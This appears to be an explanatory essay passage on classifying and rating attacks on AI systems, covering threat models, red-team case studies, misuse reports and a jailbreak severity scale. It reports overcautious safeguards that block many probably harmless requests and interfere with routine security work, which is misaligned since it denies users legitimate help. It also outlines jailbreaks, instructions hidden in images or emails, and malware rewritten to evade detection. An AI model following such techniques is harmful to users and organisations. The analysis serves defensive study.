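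Even with an agreed list, people can disagree about what counts as success. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) discusses MITRE's tests of security products, in which a product can either just record an attacker's action or identify the technique. The security company CrowdStrike claimed 100 percent coverage of the 20 steps in one of these tests, but according to the study, that claim contradicted the results on MITRE's website.

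A claim of coverage can also become less accurate without anyone changing it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion that makes it ignore a particular program or user. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them only 304 times. An attacker without special privileges could meet 64.1 percent of the exclusions based on a file's path just by choosing the right filename.

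A Sigma rule keeps its ATT&CK label however many exclusions it has, and nobody systematically checks that the labels are right. In the collection, 84 of the 329 techniques have only one rule, and maintainers were no less likely to keep an exclusion in one of those rules than in others.

The security company CardinalOps studied hundreds of companies' monitoring systems and found that 13 percent of detection rules could never raise an alert, because of problems such as missing data. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports that the systems collected enough data to detect more than 90 percent of ATT&CK techniques but covered only 21 percent.

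MITRE has started to measure coverage in units smaller than a technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) divides each technique into "implementations", or distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an attacker can schedule a task on a Windows computer through a command, a script or a direct change to the registry, and a rule that detects one of these may miss the others. If a company's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, its coverage of that technique is 2/8, even though an ordinary ATT&CK chart would show the whole technique as covered. MITRE's method also scores how easily an attacker could evade each rule and how well the rule separates attacks from normal activity.

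This is a clear improvement, and testers of language models could similarly report how many distinct kinds of role-play they tried. But the eight implementations are only the known ones. Feffer describes building the catalogue from ATT&CK's examples and an existing collection of tests, so a newly invented ninth method doesn't lower anyone's score until MITRE adds it.

### Claims that each classification can support

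A classification can support a claim about its own categories, provided that the testers say how many attacks they tried in each and how they judged the results:

| Classification | A claim that a test could support | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Testers requested every kind of harm in the company's policy | The model won't help with those harms |
| Mechanisms | Testers tried an attack from every leaf of a named taxonomy | The model resists every known technique |
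| Pairs of harm and mechanism | Testers tried every pair, or all except the ones they list | No technique works for any of these harms |
| Primitives sampled at random | At most a stated share of combinations works, allowing for judge errors | No combination works |
| ATT&CK or ATLAS techniques | The company has tested a defence against each listed technique | The company is protected against that percentage of attacks |
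| Weaknesses | After a repair, several attacks thought to share a weakness failed | The weakness is gone |
| Stages | The defences stopped test attacks at each listed stage | An attacker can't go around those stages |

One advantage of measuring test coverage against a list of harms is that a company can decide when the list is complete. If its policy forbids eleven kinds of harm, a tester can cover all eleven. Attackers can keep inventing new techniques, but a claim of thorough testing against jailbreaks still needs a list of techniques, and the claim can cover only those on the list.

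Sampling supports a stronger claim because it covers combinations that nobody has tried. But the claim applies only to the space the testers sampled from, and attackers don't choose at random. Expert testing partly makes up for this by showing what someone with experience can do with the same material, though it doesn't give a statistical limit.

Timm and colleagues say that meeting their standard doesn't guarantee a secure model, because the standard leaves out some attacks and harms, but that failing it shows a developer's safeguards are behind the state of the art. Failing is informative because a single working jailbreak disproves a claim of robustness, and because other developers have stopped the same attacks with publicly known methods.

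A pass applies only to the kinds of attacks and systems tested. All 1,500 variants came from a user typing to a chatbot, and the MLCommons benchmark also excludes systems that use tools. A model could get a perfect result on both and still follow instructions in an outsider's email to forward the accountant's invoice.

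## Which classification fits a threat model and a severity judgement

The risk from an outsider's email depends on who might send it, what they would want and how much effort they would make. A company needs a threat model to answer these questions before it chooses tests or defences. Once somebody has found a working attack, the company needs a severity judgement to decide how urgently to respond.

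### What each classification contributes

A threat model for an AI system should cover at least the actor, their goal, their access (such as a chat window, a mailbox or the training data), their knowledge of the system, the asset the defender wants to protect, and the money, time and skill the attack requires.

| Part | Goal list | Technique list | Kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Blank | Blank | Blank |
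| Goal | Filled, at the level of harm or security violation | Blank, unless it also lists tactics | Final stage only |
| Access | Blank | Partly: hidden instructions require a way to reach something the model reads | Mostly filled: the way in and the permissions that later stages need |
| Knowledge | Blank | Partly: some techniques require the model's internals | Partly: what the attacker learns through reconnaissance |
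| Asset | Partly: the kind of asset, such as private data | Blank | Partly: what the attacker can reach |
| Cost | Blank | Partly: some techniques need more skill or computing power | Partly: the steps an attacker has to complete |

For the office assistant, a list of goals would include confidential documents as something to protect. A list of techniques would include hidden instructions, which an outsider can deliver by email. A kill chain would also show that the assistant has to be able to send documents out of the company.

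None of the three shows who would want to attack. A competitor, a criminal gang and a bored teenager could all send the same email to get the same invoice, but the competitor might keep trying for months. NIST's attacker objectives don't identify the attacker either. A company has to work out who its likely attackers are from other evidence, such as past incidents in its industry.

The effort an attack takes is also hard to judge from a list, because it depends on the target and the date. A role-play prompt takes almost no effort to copy, but finding one that works on a well-defended model may take hundreds of attempts.

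### When research starts from a technique

Researchers can study a technique for years without asking who would use it. In the 2010s, many studied tiny changes to an image that people can't see but that make a classifier mislabel it. They proposed dozens of defences and often described the problem as a security risk. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most papers on these defences studied a contest between attacker and defender that didn't correspond to any specific security concern.

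In the usual version of this game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image x and looks for a change δ that makes the classifier get x + δ wrong. The change has to be small, so that

‖δ‖ < ε

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the limit. More than fifty papers used rules like these.

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and possible actions, as well as who moves first and whether the game repeats. They described five levels of freedom that an attacker might have:

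- Make only changes that nobody can detect.
- Make any change that preserves the content. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers won't mind.
- Use any input that doesn't look suspicious, such as a disguise that gets past a guard.
- Use any input that delivers a particular payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email.
- Use any input at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

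They found plausible examples for the last four but no compelling real system for the first, which was closest to the game most papers studied.

Their best-known example is an attack, imagined in several papers, that subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. Someone who wants to cause a crash could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, so a defence against subtle changes would do little to stop this attacker. Many of the proposed defences also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, so adding one could make the car less safe by causing more mistakes with ordinary signs.

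Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. They changed the background of each image as much as they liked but left the digit readable, and the defence failed every time. In another test, they drew a line across the image in a random direction. This required no knowledge of how the classifier worked and usually fooled it within about six attempts.

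This doesn't mean that classifying by technique is a mistake. In these papers, the technique was chosen first and an attacker was looked for afterwards, and that attacker usually had easier options than the technique.

Later work has answered part of the criticism. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that research on language models almost always lets the attacker write anything. This is much closer to what real attackers can do, because someone who wants malware has no reason to make a prompt look innocent to a human reader.

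But removing the limit made results harder to compare. An image attack succeeds when the label is wrong, whereas a jailbreak succeeds when the reply is "harmful", which has no formal definition. It also isn't clear what should count as an attack. If a user supplies a dangerous text and asks a model to repeat it, the reply is dangerous but the user has gained nothing. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers say whether they are studying a real security risk or a well-defined scientific problem, because the two call for different standards.

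*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the six most studied attacks on AI with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six threat models applied to real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely get in practice. A threat model therefore needs as much evidence for its knowledge and access rows as for its goal.

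### Recording goals and techniques together

Microsoft's AI red team records several parts of a threat model for each finding. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the scheme, which has five main fields:

- System: the model or application under test.
- Actor: the person the testers are imitating, such as a scammer or an ordinary user.
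- Tactics, techniques and procedures: what the actor does, with labels from ATT&CK or ATLAS where possible.
- Weakness: the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- Impact: what happens as a result, such as a data leak or harmful content.

One finding can include several techniques, weaknesses and impacts. The scheme has no separate fields for the attacker's knowledge or costs, although testers could mention them in the description of the actor.

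Impact is the last field in the record, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with it when planning a test. The testers decide which outcomes would matter and then work backwards to ways an attacker could cause them. A model that summarises patient records needs different tests from the same model in a creative writing tool. The model's abilities then narrow the choice of techniques. For instance, testing Base64-encoded prompts on a small model that can't read them would probably waste time.

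By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail:

1. A model that accepts images usually refused illegal requests when testers typed them, but often complied when they put the instructions in an image.
2. Testers assured a language model that nobody would be harmed and gave it advice on persuasion. They then connected it to speech software to make an automated scammer.
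3. Testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.
4. Testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as secretaries and bosses without mentioning gender, then counted how it portrayed them.
5. A video-processing application used an outdated component, so an attacker could upload a malicious file and potentially reach the company's internal resources.

The attacks in these cases were fairly simple. None required the attacker to calculate how each part of a prompt affected the model, as GCG does. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that basic methods often worked as well as more technical ones like GCG, and sometimes better. They also cite an earlier study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector. The attackers used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

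Simple techniques can be part of a complicated attack. In another operation, the red team used prompts in a less common language to find an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that got the model to write a script using those functions, and ran the script to steal private data. They wrote all the prompts by hand.

These are Microsoft's own examples, and its testers aren't criminals, so the cases can't show how often real attackers use simple methods. The pattern may also change. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, most models took few resources to jailbreak at the time, so attackers had little reason to use more sophisticated methods. If defences make the simple attacks fail, the sophisticated ones may become worth the extra resources.

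The weakness field was much more useful for ordinary software than for models. In the video case, it contained a standard identifier for a known type of flaw, and engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In the first three cases, it listed "insufficient" or "improper" safety training, which gives an engineer little idea of what to change.

The actor field helps separate attacks from failures that affect ordinary users, such as the distressed user in the third case. Bullwinkel and colleagues think producing harmful content for someone who didn't try to get it is probably worse than producing it for someone who did. A record of only the technique and the impact would leave out this difference.

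### What people have done with AI

Reports of real misuse can help identify the actor and the goal in a threat model. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, collected 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used what an AI system could already do, such as imitating a voice, rather than attacking the system itself.

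Many of these cases weren't attacks in the sense of breaking a developer's rules, and even those that were, such as fraud, often required no special technique. In one fraud, criminals used AI to impersonate several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call, and the worker transferred $25 million to them.

All the prompt injections and jailbreaks in the dataset came from research or testing. Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world cases of people compromising AI systems. One was a tool that lets artists corrupt the training data of models that copy their work, and the other was a chatbot that gave users uncensored answers.

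The most common goals were more informative:

- Influencing public opinion: 27 percent.
- Making money from products or services, such as mass-produced articles: 21 percent.
- Scams and fraud: 18 percent.
- Harassment: 6 percent.

The techniques alone wouldn't have shown people's goals. Impersonation appeared 22 times in connection with fraud, 20 times with attempts to influence opinion and four times with parody. Someone deciding how to respond to a fake video of a politician would need to know which of these purposes it served.

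However, media reports are a poor way to count jailbreaks. A journalist can see a fake video but not the prompt that produced it, and a successful jailbreak may never become public. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the real number of attacks on AI systems may be higher than the reports show. They also had to infer many of the attackers' goals from the reporting.

AI companies can see the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas, most of which are goals or harms, such as fraud, surveillance and work on weapons. Distillation, which here means secretly using one model's answers to train a rival, is closer to a technique.

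A Russian-speaking group used Claude for espionage against government and military targets, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. This weakens Bianco's argument that tools take attackers a lot of time and effort to replace, and a threat model based on older attacks may overestimate how much they need.

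Another set of cases involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Like the Russian group, they used AI to break into systems and extract data, but they wanted money. They would have been interested in different victims, so a company could learn more about whether it was a likely target from the attackers' goals than from their methods.

Goals were much harder to identify in biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One scientist asked for help with a grant application for research on altering the chikungunya virus at a military institute. Anthropic didn't know whether the work was meant for a weapon and didn't claim that the scientists intended harm. A label such as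 "weapons development" would therefore describe a possible outcome rather than a known goal.

Attackers' actions at each stage can also be a better guide to danger than their overall goal. Guru and colleagues studied banned accounts that were all involved in malicious cyber activity, so a broad goal label couldn't distinguish them, but lateral movement helped identify the most dangerous. The number of techniques was a poor guide to both risk and skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

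The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) adds that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may avoid them. The September report is even less representative, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases for it.

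On this evidence, goals are a better guide than techniques to who might attack a company and what they would try to take. Lists of jailbreak techniques would have missed most of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues found, at least as the media reported it. But goals were less useful when intent was unclear or everyone in the sample wanted roughly the same thing.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which was better than almost all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to selected organisations. Claude Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was available to the public.

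Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next few days. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had jailbroken Fable 5. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday the government told Anthropic it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a source at the company. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5.30 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

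The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

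Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5. As a safety margin, it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it considered this a minor jailbreak that had reached only into that margin. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, didn't work for Anthropic, but the company had given her Amazon's report to read. She largely agreed with Anthropic and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

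The government seems to have been more concerned about what the model could do if its safeguards failed. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking also said Anthropic should have fixed the jailbreak or paused access, but had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic was judging what this jailbreak had unlocked, while the government was worried about what the next one might unlock. A narrow jailbreak can be harmless and still be evidence that the safeguards are weaker than the developer thought. The strength of that evidence depends on the technique, particularly on whether it could be adapted to more dangerous requests.

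The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure applies to one known technique, so it isn't evidence about unfamiliar ones. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak in the restored model. This is broader evidence, but it also has limits.

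The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5's original safeguards already caused similar problems, and Mishcon de Reya had found that they interfered with routine security work.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. A user may therefore still get much the same help. This makes sense if the aim is only to withhold abilities that other models lack, but it means the 99 percent figure doesn't measure how much harm the new classifier prevents.

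### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The episode led Anthropic to propose a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic bases the level on four measures:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
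- Breadth: how many different attack tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

The first two measures concern what the attacker gains, and the other two concern how easily someone can find or use the jailbreak, so together they combine information about goals and techniques. A list of harms might show that a jailbreak helps with malware without showing that the prompt is already on a public forum. If the same jailbreak were classified only by technique, the entry might mention role-play but leave out that the resulting malware is useless.

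To rate a jailbreak, an assessor scores capability gain first. If there is none, the rating is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a provisional level. The assessor can't lower this level but can raise it if the score seems to understate the danger, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of cyberattack rates CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless textbook example of an attack on a database rates CJS-0.

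The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it is used. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been a major gain for an attacker. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0, because any scanner can find the flaw.

This is sensible for a single jailbreak. But if several companies release models that readily help with a dangerous task, a jailbreak for that task gets a lower severity rating on every other model, even though attackers as a whole may be better off. The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, so it can't replace an assessment of the total danger.

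The Amazon jailbreak would probably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were right, since weaker models could do the same things. The scale Anthropic proposed therefore supports its own side of the recent dispute, which is a good reason for someone else to check the scores, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. Checking what other models can do also takes time. Anthropic had about two weeks to review the evidence with the government and Amazon, whereas the government had originally given it 90 minutes to act.

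Adding the scores is also open to criticism. Suppose all four measures run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. One jailbreak scores 4 for gain and 4 for breadth but 0 for both measures of ease. Another scores 2 on every measure. Both total 8 and get the same provisional level. But the first could be far more dangerous in the hands of an intelligence service that had discovered it, however hard it was for others to find.

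There is a reasonable argument for adding. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic "in spirit", with each level several times more serious than the last. If each score is the logarithm of some underlying quantity, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities:

log G + log B + log W + log D = log(G × B × W × D)

Here G, B, W and D stand for gain, breadth, weaponisation and discoverability. People often multiply the size of a harm by its likelihood, but this works only if a one-point step means about the same on each measure, which is hard to establish when people score the measures by judgement.

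The scale may also underrate jailbreaks that mainly help beginners. Capability gain gets its highest score when the output matches the work of experts or greatly speeds them up. In its September report, Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. A jailbreak that teaches experts nothing could still let many more people carry out attacks. Breadth counts tasks rather than people, so it wouldn't capture this, and the two measures of ease would capture it only partly.

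Discoverability can change quickly too. Under the draft, a technique scores 0 if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential or if finding it takes months of specialist work. These cases differ because a confidential technique may be easy for someone else to rediscover. CNAS mentions reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 at several companies. If researchers at those companies had all found the same method independently, keeping Amazon's report secret would have offered little protection.

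Some of these problems may be acceptable in a first draft. Anthropic says any way of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the scoring of ordinary software flaws and argues that a problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity. With a shared scale, Anthropic and the government could at least have seen which facts they disagreed about. The scale's usefulness will depend on whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and published examples can't show that.

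The scale also covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it excludes scams without a cyber element. It would be a poor way to rate the theft of the accountant's invoice. The outsider gained a document but no new ability to attack computers, so the capability gain would be zero and the scoring would stop there. That attack's severity depends on what was in the invoice and who received it.
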